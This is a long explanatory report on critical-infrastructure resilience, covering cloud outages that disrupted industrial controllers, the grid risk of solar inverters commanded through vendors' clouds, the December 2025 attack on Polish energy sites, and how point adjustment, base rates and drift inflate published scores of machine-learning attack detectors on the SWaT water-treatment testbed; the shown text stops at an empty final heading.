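On 20 October 2026, exactly a year after the AWS outage, a Google data centre in London lost power because of a mistake in its PLCs. Neiss (2026) reconstructs the failure in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*. The site has two power feeds, and engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs by opening a circuit breaker. When an underground cable on feed A failed, the PLCs should have started the generators. But they still measured voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open breaker, and their program did not check the breaker's position. Both redundant controllers ran the same logic, so neither detected the outage, and the batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m.

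Google restored power 80 minutes later, but the main disruption lasted just over six hours because storage systems needed time to recover. Haranas reports problems at banks, courts and hospitals. The redundant controllers would have passed the usual factory test. The useful test was to simulate the loss of feed A with the breaker on feed B open, which takes a few hours of careful work and no new equipment.

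In March 2026, war caused a different kind of failure when drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the damaged services (The National, 2026). w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* cites AWS's statement that two of the three zones in the UAE region were significantly impaired, and that some services in the third had trouble because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they assume a disaster will hit one zone at a time.

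### The arithmetic of shared dependence

Suppose ten water utilities each use a cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If the services fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If all ten utilities depend on one region and lose service only when it fails, they are all down together 0.1% of the time.

| Expected hours a year | Ten independent services | One shared region |
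|---|---|---|
| A given utility is down | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| At least one utility is down | 87 | 8.8 |
| All ten are down together | Effectively zero | 8.8 |

A single utility sees no difference and may reasonably choose the same provider as everyone else. The region is worse off, because neighbours can lend staff, tankers or laboratory time to one utility in trouble but not to ten at once. On 6 November 2026 a data-centre failure in Japan stopped 128 financial institutions with 3,430 branches, according to Kommersant's *Масштабные технические сбои в мире осенью 2026 года* (2026).

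Partial independence helps less than people might expect. If only a tenth of each utility's downtime comes from a shared cause, all ten utilities still fail together for about 53 minutes a year. The same problem affects backup providers. Two services that are each down 0.1% of the time would fail together for about 32 seconds a year if they were truly independent, but for 8.8 hours if both ran in one region. In ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, a payments executive asks how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Utilities should ask their vendors the same question in writing.

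The 0.1% is an average, and the downtime rarely comes as many short outages. The AWS outage alone lasted more than 8.8 hours, and Microsoft's lasted almost three times as long. An operator therefore needs a fallback that can run for a day, even if its contract allows only a few hours of downtime a year.

### Cutting the connection on purpose

To test for this, engineers can extend the disconnection check from the site test and run the process on the fallback for a set period. They first write down what should happen, such as the PLC holding the last approved chlorine dose, and the limits at which they will stop the test. They can begin with a hardware-in-the-loop test, then disconnect one pumping station for an hour, and finally the whole plant. They record how long staff take to notice the disconnection, whether the process stays within its limits, and what staff could no longer see or do.

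Short tests can miss failures that take hours to appear. AWS's leases took more than two hours to expire, and a plant's saved logins may also work for hours before they need renewing. Engineers should restart a device and log an operator out while the connection is down, because equipment that keeps running through an outage may be unable to start during one. They should also simulate a partial failure, in which the service responds slowly or returns wrong data, since AWS's support site could handle a lack of response but not incorrect responses. Finally, they should test reconnection to check that a dosing command queued for 12 hours does not take effect when the link returns.

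Some operators will learn basic facts about their own systems from the exercise. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 26% of AI deployments in plant operations can write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could.

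A test lasting a full day would cover the length of the AWS and Microsoft outages, and 48 hours leaves some margin. If a small waterworks puts two extra operators on duty around the clock, a 48-hour test takes 96 hours of their work, plus planning. Many utilities could do this once a year, though not every site could. Outages caused by war damage can last much longer than any sensible test, so operators also need a plan for moving to another region or working without the product.

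John Strand, who owns a security company, points out in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that isolating some old systems causes serious operational problems. Operators should test those systems on a simulated plant. A new product that operators are afraid to disconnect fails the disconnection test, and it is better to find that out before buying it.

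### How long plants can run by hand

SANS surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026, and only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). All the security chiefs who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of their office IT, though SANS warns that this sample was smaller.

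The 15% figure probably understates how many could cope with the loss of one cloud-based product, because their PLCs and control room would still work. It is more accurate for a plant that has moved its whole SCADA system to the cloud. The large "don't know" group is more worrying, since they could find out by running a test. Only 58% of the leaders' tabletop exercises require plant managers and frontline staff to attend, although these staff would have to run the process during an outage.

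Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least yearly and include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster. SANS recommends yearly tests with the operators who would run manual mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

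### The case for the cloud

Keeping everything on site can be worse. AWS engineers found the cause of a midnight fault in 50 minutes, while a town waterworks with one IT employee might not notice a failed server until morning. If that server fails once every four years and takes two days to replace, it is down for an average of 12 hours a year, more than the cloud service in the example above. Staffing is a weakness at larger organisations too. Of the SANS respondents, 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

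Cloud providers can also patch their own servers without waiting for a plant's next planned outage, though the CrowdStrike update showed that fast updates still need a staged rollout. They also offer redundancy that few small utilities could build. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. However, customers have to arrange and pay for the copies themselves, and test that their software switches over to them.

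The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on cloud-hosted SCADA in 2024. The guidance neither recommends nor rejects moving SCADA to the cloud, and leaves each organisation to decide based on its own risks, according to Drives & Controls' *UK cyber centre offers advice on moving Scada to the cloud*. It warns that the move "fundamentally alters the traditional management, security boundaries, connectivity model" and access controls because it connects the system to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Security Guidance For Cloud-Hosted SCADA*. Power-grid operators must also follow binding rules on cloud use.

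Cloud services are easiest to accept for functions that a plant can lose for two days, such as archives, maintenance forecasts and advice to operators. For a dose that the plant needs every few minutes, the cloud can still suggest a better set point, as long as a controller on site can calculate a safe dose without the cloud.

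## Solar inverters controlled through vendors' clouds

Disconnecting a product from its cloud shows what happens when the vendor's service goes down, but not what happens when the service stays up and sends a harmful command to every device it manages. Solar power is an obvious example of this risk because millions of homes and businesses have equipment that takes instructions from a manufacturer's servers. Losing every system on one vendor's servers might noticeably affect the grid, although losing one household's panels would not.

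### What an inverter does and who can command it

Solar panels produce direct current, while the grid carries alternating current, which in Europe completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). An inverter converts the panels' output to alternating current in step with the grid and controls how much power they deliver. According to *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study of solar equipment by the cybersecurity company Forescout, a home system generates about 5 to 15 kilowatts (kW), a business system around 100 kW, and a solar farm at least 1 megawatt (MW), or 1,000 kW.

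A communication module usually connects a home inverter to the internet and sends its readings to the vendor's cloud. This lets owners check their power output on a phone and installers diagnose faults without a visit. The cloud can also send commands back over the same link. The Hungarian solar association MNNSZ explains in Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) that vendors can usually change an inverter's settings and replace its firmware (the software built into the device) remotely.

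An owner's account should reach only the owner's inverter, and an installer's account may reach the inverters of all that installer's customers. The vendor's servers can reach every system connected to them, which can be thousands or even millions, according to PV Tech's *Addressing the growing cybersecurity concerns within solar*. Large solar farms are less exposed, because engineers often run them from a utility's control centre instead of the manufacturer's cloud. Farms of that size produce about 57% of the Netherlands' solar power.

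### Forescout's search for flaws

Forescout's researchers examined the six vendors that shipped the most inverters in 2022. They found 46 new flaws, all in the products of three vendors.

| Vendor | Share of 2022 shipments | New flaws | What an attacker could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 29% | None found | |
| Sungrow | 23% | 15 | Take over devices, read users' data |
| Ginlong Solis | 8% | None found | |
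| Growatt | 6% | 30 | Take over accounts and devices, read users' data |
| GoodWe | 5% | None found | |
| SMA | 3% | 1 | Run programs on the vendor's cloud platform |

"None found" is weak evidence of good security. The researchers had limited time, and for some vendors they had no test account.

Many of the flaws were in servers that answered requests about an inverter without checking whether the requester had a right to access it. Some of Growatt's servers did not even require a login. Sungrow had also built the same passwords into every copy of its software, and its communication module copied incoming data into memory without checking that the data would fit. That flaw is similar to the missing check that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers.

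In a demonstration, Forescout's team took remote control of Sungrow inverters by combining two flaws. Flaws in Growatt's cloud were enough on their own to let an attacker act as an inverter's owner and switch it off. But Forescout warns that flaws in a cloud portal do not automatically give an attacker full control of the inverters connected to it.

Sungrow and SMA fixed all the flaws Forescout reported and asked it to check the repairs. Growatt also fixed its flaws, but finished three and a half months after Forescout sent the details. Another researcher, Vangelis Stykas, says he reported similar flaws to Growatt in 2022 and never got an answer. Each vendor could repair its cloud platform for all customers in one step. Sungrow's communication modules also needed new firmware, which users had to install, so some modules may still be running the old version.

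### 300,000 inverters at once

Generation has to match demand almost instantly. If a lot of generation disappears, the grid's frequency falls below 50 hertz until other plants raise their output. Continental Europe's grid operators design the system to withstand a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), which they call the reference incident. That equals the output of 300,000 inverters producing 10 kW each, or about 1% of the 269 GW of solar capacity that Europe had at the end of 2023.

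A loss of 3 GW should not cause a blackout, because the reserves exist to cover it. Forescout did not simulate a larger loss. It relied on Dabrowski and colleagues, who calculated in 2017 that an extra 4.5 GW of demand would push the frequency below 49 hertz, the point at which operators must start cutting customers off. Forescout assumes that losing 4.5 GW of generation would have a similar effect. Goerke and colleagues (2024) estimated that an attacker would need 536,000 home inverters to reach 4.5 GW. That is about 8.4 kW each, which assumes that every inverter is running at full power.

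Switching off an inverter removes only what it is producing at that moment, so the weather changes the number an attacker needs:

| Output of each 10 kW inverter | Inverters needed for 3 GW | Inverters needed for 4.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 20% | 1,500,000 | 2,250,000 |
| 0% (night) | Impossible | Impossible |

An attack through a vendor's cloud works only if the sun is shining, all the inverters are online, and the same command works on different models and firmware versions. The attacker also needs control of the vendor's servers, or a flaw that gives access to hundreds of thousands of accounts, and the vendor must not notice the attack in time to stop it.

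The commands also have to take effect at nearly the same time. If the platform can send 1,000 commands a second, shutting down 300,000 inverters takes five minutes. The grid would lose 10 MW a second, which gives other plants time to respond. An attacker could avoid the delay if the inverters accept commands in advance and carry them out at a set time, so a tester needs to check whether they do.

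On some days a smaller loss might be enough. Sri Lanka had a cascading power failure in February 2025, with no attacker involved, on a day when demand was low and rooftop solar output was high. Forescout also argues that raising and lowering output repeatedly would disturb the frequency more than a single shutdown. Nobody has shown this on a real grid.

Large numbers of inverters can also stop together by accident. During a 2016 wildfire in California, a grid disturbance led to a loss of solar output, and the industry recommended new inverter settings the following year. heise online's *Balcony power plants* describes an automatic firmware update from the Chinese manufacturer Deye that left some small systems unable to feed in electricity. Even owners who had blocked one internet address in their firewall to prevent the update received it. A staged rollout would have limited the damage, as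 it would have in the CrowdStrike case.

### The Deye shutdowns of November 2024

In November 2024 some Deye-made inverters in the United States stopped working and showed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. Early reports linked the shutdown to Sol-Ark, an American company whose inverters contain Deye hardware and software, and heise online's *Photovoltaics* described the dead units as Sol-Ark's. BornCity, a German technology blog, later published a correction from one of its sources, who said the shutdown had not affected any Sol-Ark inverters. The affected units had apparently reached American buyers through other sellers.

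A commercial dispute is the most likely explanation. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, said the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered owners discounted replacements.

Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown a message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not controlled them remotely. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* contradicts both points and adds that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If that is right, something probably reached the others over the internet. The firmware may also have contained a regional lock, which could stop an inverter without anyone sending a command that day. None of these accounts includes a reliable count of the dead inverters or a technical examination of one.

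Either way, owners lost working equipment for a reason unrelated to its condition. A buyer can test for this with little work before ordering in bulk. The vendor lists every condition under which its software will not run, including licence and location checks. The buyer then registers one unit to a different dealer or country, leaves another offline for several weeks, and sees whether both keep generating.

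### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers set out to destroy equipment at Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The attackers broke into the farms through the sites' own remote-access equipment, not through an inverter vendor's cloud.

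Each farm's firewall accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. CERT Polska could not work out exactly how the attackers got in because the attackers had wiped the logs. Some of the firewalls had known security holes in the past, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across many sites. Behind the firewalls, the attackers found controllers and network adapters that still had their factory passwords, and corrupted or reset the devices.

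The attackers damaged the equipment that connects the farms to the grid operators, who could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating because they did not need that link to produce power. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

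At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to run a program that destroys data, but security software of the same general type as CrowdStrike's Falcon blocked it. A smaller plant that heats homes for about 50,000 people lost part of its process. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attackers from a wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Through that network they reached a PLC at the smaller plant that still had its factory password.

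From there they stopped other PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant's managers first assumed that one of the contractors working there that day had made a mistake.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The security companies ESET and Dragos suspect a different group, with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

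Inexpensive tests would have found several of these weaknesses. A tester can try the factory password on every device at a farm in a few hours. The attack shows that this is worth doing, because operators' computers survived where they had a different administrator password that the attackers failed to guess. Some of the controllers could check that new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched the feature on. To test the private mobile network, an engineer can connect a laptop at one site and try to reach equipment at another, which should take an afternoon. CERT Polska found that the faulty configuration this test would reveal was common in Poland.

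The attackers automated part of the damage, but they still had to get into the farms one at a time. Control of a vendor's cloud would have saved them that work. The private network gave them a similar shortcut on a smaller scale, because it let them reach a heat plant through one of the farms after they had failed to break the plant's firewall.

### What a certificate for one inverter leaves out

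A laboratory can check that an inverter disconnects when the grid fails and rejects a wrong password. It would also pass an inverter that switches off when its owner's account tells it to, because that is correct behaviour. The danger comes from 300,000 inverters receiving the same valid command, and no inverter can detect what the others have received. Testing only inverters would also miss most of the earlier flaws and incidents in solar equipment that Forescout compiled, since most involved monitoring products or cloud platforms and few involved the inverters themselves.

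Reliability figures for one device have the same limitation. Suppose each of the 300,000 inverters fails independently once in ten years. About 82 will fail on an average day and the grid will lose 0.8 MW, whereas one bad update could remove 3,000 MW.

A test of the whole fleet would start with a list of every account and server that can send commands, and how many megawatts each one controls. The list should include the vendor's staff, installers and the company that hosts the cloud. It might take a few days to compile if the vendor cooperates. Testers could then check, for example, whether one stolen password at a large installer could switch off a city's rooftop solar power.

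Next, testers would look for missing permission checks. They would set up two accounts with one inverter each, then use the first account to try every function on the second account's inverter. They would repeat the attempts without logging in. This is ordinary work for a security tester and would probably take only weeks for each vendor. It would have had a good chance of finding many of the Growatt and Sungrow flaws.

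Testing should cover the vendor's own defences, using a copy of the platform with a few thousand simulated inverters. A tester with a genuine staff account orders them all to shut down. The platform should require a second person's approval, limit how many megawatts can change in a minute, and raise an alarm that someone answers. The tester then repeats the order as a scheduled command and as a firmware update. The copy is expensive to build, but a vendor with millions of customers should already have one for testing its releases.

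Engineers also need to know how the grid would respond. They can run a hardware-in-the-loop test with several real inverters and simulate the rest of the fleet in software. They simulate a full shutdown on a sunny day with low demand, then let every inverter reconnect at once, since a sudden return of 3 GW is also a disturbance. Grid operators would have to help model the reserves. Finally, the engineers run the usual disconnection test on the real inverters.

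Households and most solar farms could not run these tests. But six vendors accounted for 74% of shipments in 2022, so regulators or grid operators could cover most of the market with six sets of tests. They would have to repeat at least the permission checks after major changes to a platform.

### Restrictions on vendors

European governments have mostly responded by restricting who may supply or control inverters. Chinese companies make about 80% of the solar inverters that Europe imports, according to an estimate given in the European Parliament. Estonia's foreign intelligence service advised against Chinese devices in solar farms in February 2024. That November, Lithuania approved a ban on remote access to solar management systems by manufacturers from countries it considers a threat. The ban addresses the fleet risk directly by removing the manufacturer's ability to command the hardware,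 which can stay in place, but it cannot stop an attacker who steals an installer's password.

In April 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance that bars EU funding for projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers, including companies under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Huawei is among the companies affected (Clark and Martuscelli, 2026, *Commission blocks EU funding for Huawei solar tech*). The restriction also covers the power converters in battery storage. For projects connected to the EU grid, the transition ended on 1 November 2026, a deadline the Commission kept despite warnings from investors and the renewables industry (Euronews, 2026, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*). Other projects have until 15 April 2027, and pv Europe lists exemptions for cases such as delays of more than a year.

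This is a condition on funding and does not ban imports, so a household can still buy a Chinese inverter with its own money. But it affects a large part of the market. The European Investment Bank, which has to apply the rule, financed about a fifth of the solar capacity the EU added in 2025, Világgazdaság reports.

An unnamed EU official told reporters that some countries could, in the worst case, cause blackouts in Europe, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС забороняє китайські сонячні інвертори через кіберзагрози*. Part of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check how likely the Commission thinks this is. Erika Langerová, an energy security researcher at the Czech Technical University, called the EU's funding restriction "simply basic risk management" in PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026). European manufacturers, who stand to gain sales,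 also support it and say they can meet the demand.

pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) makes the opposing case: attackers use the weakest route available, and once they are inside a plant it hardly matters where the inverter came from. The Polish attack supports this. The devices that CERT Polska names came from companies such as Fortinet, Hitachi and Siemens, none of them Chinese. SMA, a German company, also had a serious flaw in its cloud. However, security against outsiders does nothing about a manufacturer that misuses its own access, or whose government orders it to, and that is the main reason to restrict suppliers. A secure Chinese platform would still be under the control of a Chinese company.

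The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restriction to reduce new solar and storage installations in the EU by 3% between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). The EU is still negotiating a revision of its Cybersecurity Act that could go further, and a draft from September 2026 would target individual suppliers instead of countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act will separately set security requirements for connected products, whatever their origin.

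A mass shutdown is probably not close. The incidents so far have been much smaller. In 2019 an attack on a firewall left an American utility unable to monitor 500 MW of wind and solar power for 12 hours, but generation continued. In 2024 attackers hijacked 800 solar monitoring devices in Japan, apparently without trying to affect the power supply. Forescout, which sells security products, gives very large capacity figures for the three vendors with flaws, but these are worldwide totals spread over many separate grids.

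Meanwhile, attackers have easier targets in solar devices that anyone can reach from the internet. In a later count, Forescout found about 35,000 of them, 76% in Europe, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*. Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) reports that Denmark's SektorCERT, which monitors threats to critical infrastructure, considers small private installations especially exposed.

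Poland's energy ministry has chosen a remedy that better fits what went wrong there. On 12 November 2026 it recommended that grid operators write security requirements into their agreements with solar farms, wind farms and storage sites, including the use of hardware and software that the manufacturer still supports, according to pv magazine's *Poland pushes for cybersecurity requirements for renewables grid connections* (2026). Grid operators could use the same agreements to require fleet tests, and vendors would have a reason to comply because they could not sell inverters that were barred from connecting.

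## Machine-learning attack detectors on a water-treatment testbed

The managers of the Polish heat plant first blamed a contractor for the attack. Anomaly detection could shorten that kind of confusion. An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern of a plant's readings and raises an alarm when new readings depart from it. It doesn't control any equipment, so its errors can't open a valve, but they can still do harm. Operators who get dozens of false alarms in a shift will probably stop checking them and may then ignore a real one.

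Researchers have published near-perfect scores for machine-learning attack detectors on data from a small water-treatment testbed in Singapore. The scores were high partly because of how the researchers calculated them, so a buyer has to know how a vendor calculated a score before relying on it.

### The testbed and its eleven days of data

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a working plant that treats about 19 litres of water a minute. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, opened it in March 2015 with money from the defence ministry and guidance from the national water agency, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Each of its six stages has its own PLC, and operators supervise the plant through SCADA software.

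| Stage | What happens | Sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw water fills a tank | 5 |
| 2 | Pumps add chemicals, including a chlorine compound | 11 |
| 3 | Ultrafiltration membranes remove fine particles | 9 |
| 4 | Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine | 9 |
| 5 | Reverse osmosis removes dissolved impurities | 13 |
| 6 | Tanks store the clean water, and a pump flushes the stage 3 membranes | 4 |

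Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe running the plant continuously for 11 days from 22 December 2015 and recording all 51 devices once a second. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four, the team launched 36 attacks by its own count (iTrust lists 41). Most targeted a single device. In one, the team switched off a pump and fed the PLC a false tank level for 12 minutes so that the tank would overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to return to normal.

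The team used its log of attack start and end times to label each reading as normal or attacked. At a real plant, as Goh and colleagues point out, researchers can only assume which readings come from faults or attacks. But the labels count the recovery after an attack as normal, so a detector that reacts to the still-disturbed water gets a false positive. *CANDI* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to changing data, reports that the attack days contain 449,919 readings of each device, 12.1% of them under attack. That share is higher than at any working plant.

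### From a prediction error to an alarm

Suppose the first tank is filling. The detector has learned from the normal days how fast the level rises when the inlet valve is open. It uses the last two minutes of readings from the whole plant to predict the next one. If it predicts a level of 512 mm and the sensor shows 515 mm, the error is small. If an attacker has replaced the reading with 700 mm, the error is 188 mm.

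The detector scales the errors of all *n* devices so that they are comparable, then combines them into an anomaly score, usually the average of their squares:

score = [(actual₁ − predicted₁)² + … + (actualₙ − predictedₙ)²] / n

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Another common type, the autoencoder, compresses the readings into a few numbers, rebuilds the readings from those numbers and uses the error as the score. Both types can learn from normal data alone, which suits plants because few have recordings of attacks.

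Researchers judge the alarms by comparing them with the labels. Precision is the share of flagged readings that came from an attack. Recall is the share of attacked readings that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If a test has 1,000 attacked readings and the detector flags 800 readings, 600 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67.

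A detector that flags every reading on SWaT's attack days is useless, but it still has an F1 of 0.22, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.12.

### Point adjustment

An hour-long attack covers 3,600 readings, but an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. Many researchers have therefore used a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any reading during an attack, they count every reading in that attack as detected. In a small example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same alarms.

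Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, tried the rule on a detector that ignores the plant and gives each reading a random score. They compared it with seven published detectors and with a neural network that they had not trained at all. These are some of their F1 scores on SWaT:

| Detector | With point adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
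| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| GDN, which learns how sensors relate to each other | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| THOC, a recurrent neural network | 0.880 | 0.612 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| USAD, a pair of linked autoencoders | 0.846 | 0.791 |

With point adjustment, the random scores beat all seven published detectors. To see why, suppose a detector flags one reading in 200 at random. A ten-minute attack has 600 readings, so the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or 95%. Point adjustment then counts about 95% of the attacked readings as detected, while the detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of the normal ones. If 12% of readings are under attack, its precision and F1 are both about 0.96.

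The untrained network did well even without point adjustment. Its predictions are all close to zero, so its anomaly score depends only on how large the readings are, and many attacks push a reading to an extreme value. GDN clearly beat the untrained network, but USAD beat it by just 0.002. Buying a trained detector that does no better than an untrained one is hard to justify.

Kim and colleagues proposed applying point adjustment only when the detector has flagged more than a chosen percentage of an attack. They also criticised researchers for picking the threshold that gives the best score on the test data. An operator has to set the threshold before any attack happens.

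### Scores from 2025 and 2026

High F1 scores still appear, such as the 0.93 to 0.98 that *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists for five standard models on SWaT. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives 0.42 for a convolutional neural network, 0.31 for an autoencoder and 0.35 for principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler statistical method that process plants have used for decades. It gives 0.08 for random scores, while Kim and colleagues reported 0.22, so even two evaluations without point adjustment are not directly comparable.

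A single attack also dominates the SWaT scores. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 attack periods, one lasting ten hours, although Goh and colleagues describe attacks of a few minutes to an hour. The attacked readings total about 15 hours. A detector that flagged the whole of the long attack, missed the other 34 and raised no false alarms would have a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.79. Several detectors in Kim and colleagues' comparison scored about that much. Scoring each attack separately would show whether those detectors caught any other attacks.

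Test results also depend on how researchers divide the data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT. For the detectors that judge one reading at a time, it pools the normal and attack days before dividing them into training and test sets. Readings a second apart are nearly identical, so the training set contains close copies of the test data. A detector in a working plant can't train on close copies of the future readings it will have to judge.

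Newer metrics have fixed part of the problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacements for point adjustment on six datasets, though not on SWaT. With a single run, random scores rarely came close to a real detector under any of them. Lyu then kept the best of 41 random attempts. Under a metric called affiliation F1, this raised the share of data series in the main dataset on which random scores came within 10% of the best real detector from 11% to 98%. Under a metric based on the precision-recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs a vendor made before reporting its best one.

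Researchers also test their detectors on few plants. Lamberts and Pennekamp (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection and found that each used an average of 1.3 datasets.

### Why a 0.1% error rate gives 86 false alarms a day

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the detector wrongly flags one normal reading in a thousand. A plant that takes one reading a second takes 86,400 a day, so it gets about 86 false alarms a day, or 29 in an eight-hour shift.

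Suppose the plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year and the detector flags all 600 readings. The same detector looks very different there than on SWaT's attack days:

| | SWaT's attack days | Plant with one attack a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings under attack | 12% | 0.002% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 99% | 2% |
| F1 | 0.996 | 0.04 |

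The same detector produces far more false alarms than real ones at the plant because attacks are much rarer there than on the testbed. Precision and F1 scores depend on the share of readings taken under attack, called the base rate, so a score measured at one base rate is a poor guide to the score at another.

This calculation slightly overstates the problem, because false positives tend to come in runs and an operator would see each run as one alarm. If the average run lasted ten seconds, the plant would have about nine false alarms a day, which is still more than 3,000 a year for one real attack.

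Published detectors often have false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%. The detector in *ASTRO* (2026) has an F1 of 0.99 on SWaT, but it raised about 20,000 false alarms in 496,800 seconds of normal operation, or roughly 3,500 a day. In an early study, *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), one of the two methods raised false alarms on 0.8% of normal windows, which would mean about 690 a day at one decision a second.

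At a given false-alarm rate, a detector that makes fewer decisions raises fewer false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used detectors that decide every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Raising an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row also reduces false alarms, but it slows detection. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) argues that plants may be better off with stable detection and few false alarms than with the highest score per reading, because too many alarms overwhelm operators and reduce their trust.

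### When normal operation changes

All these calculations assume that the false-positive rate stays at the level the engineers set. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested this assumption using the saved prediction errors of five published detectors. For each detector, they set a threshold that only 1% of the normal training readings exceeded, then applied it to the normal readings from SWaT's attack days. Four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of those normal readings.

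An operator would see an alarm that almost never switched off. The training data were only days old, so this is very fast model drift, though the study could not identify the physical cause. Recovery after attacks may explain some of it, since those readings are labeled as normal. Shi and colleagues applied their own measure of error to all five detectors, so the figures are not the alarm rates each detector's designers would have obtained.

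The fifth detector, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. It automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation, and Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues designed it so that people could understand its alarms (*GeCos Replacing Experts*). But GeCo separated attacks from normal operation poorly on data from iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* testbed, which has 123 sensors and actuators. On HAI, a dataset from a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, the training data remained a good guide to later operation for all five detectors, so drift is not inevitable.

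The usual response to drift is to update the detector's baseline for normal operation. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from a recent 12-hour window. For some detectors, the updated baseline included part of SWaT's ten-hour attack, so the attack began to look normal. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of updating with AUC, the probability that an attacked reading scores higher than a normal one (0.5 for guessing). Across three datasets, the mean AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates for every detector, and 0.809 with updates only where a separate check found signs of drift. That check used the whole recording, so a plant could not have made the same decision in advance.

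A threshold that moved with recent readings cut one detector's false-positive rate from about 80% to 3.3%, with a recall of 71%. At one reading a second, a 3.3% rate still produces about 2,850 false positives a day.

Routine maintenance could also cause false alarms. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* removes seven SWaT devices from the data because their readings never changed. Five of them are backup pumps, according to Goh and colleagues' list. The dataset has no examples of those pumps running, so a detector trained on it could flag an ordinary switch to a backup as an attack.

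### Attackers who hide from the detector

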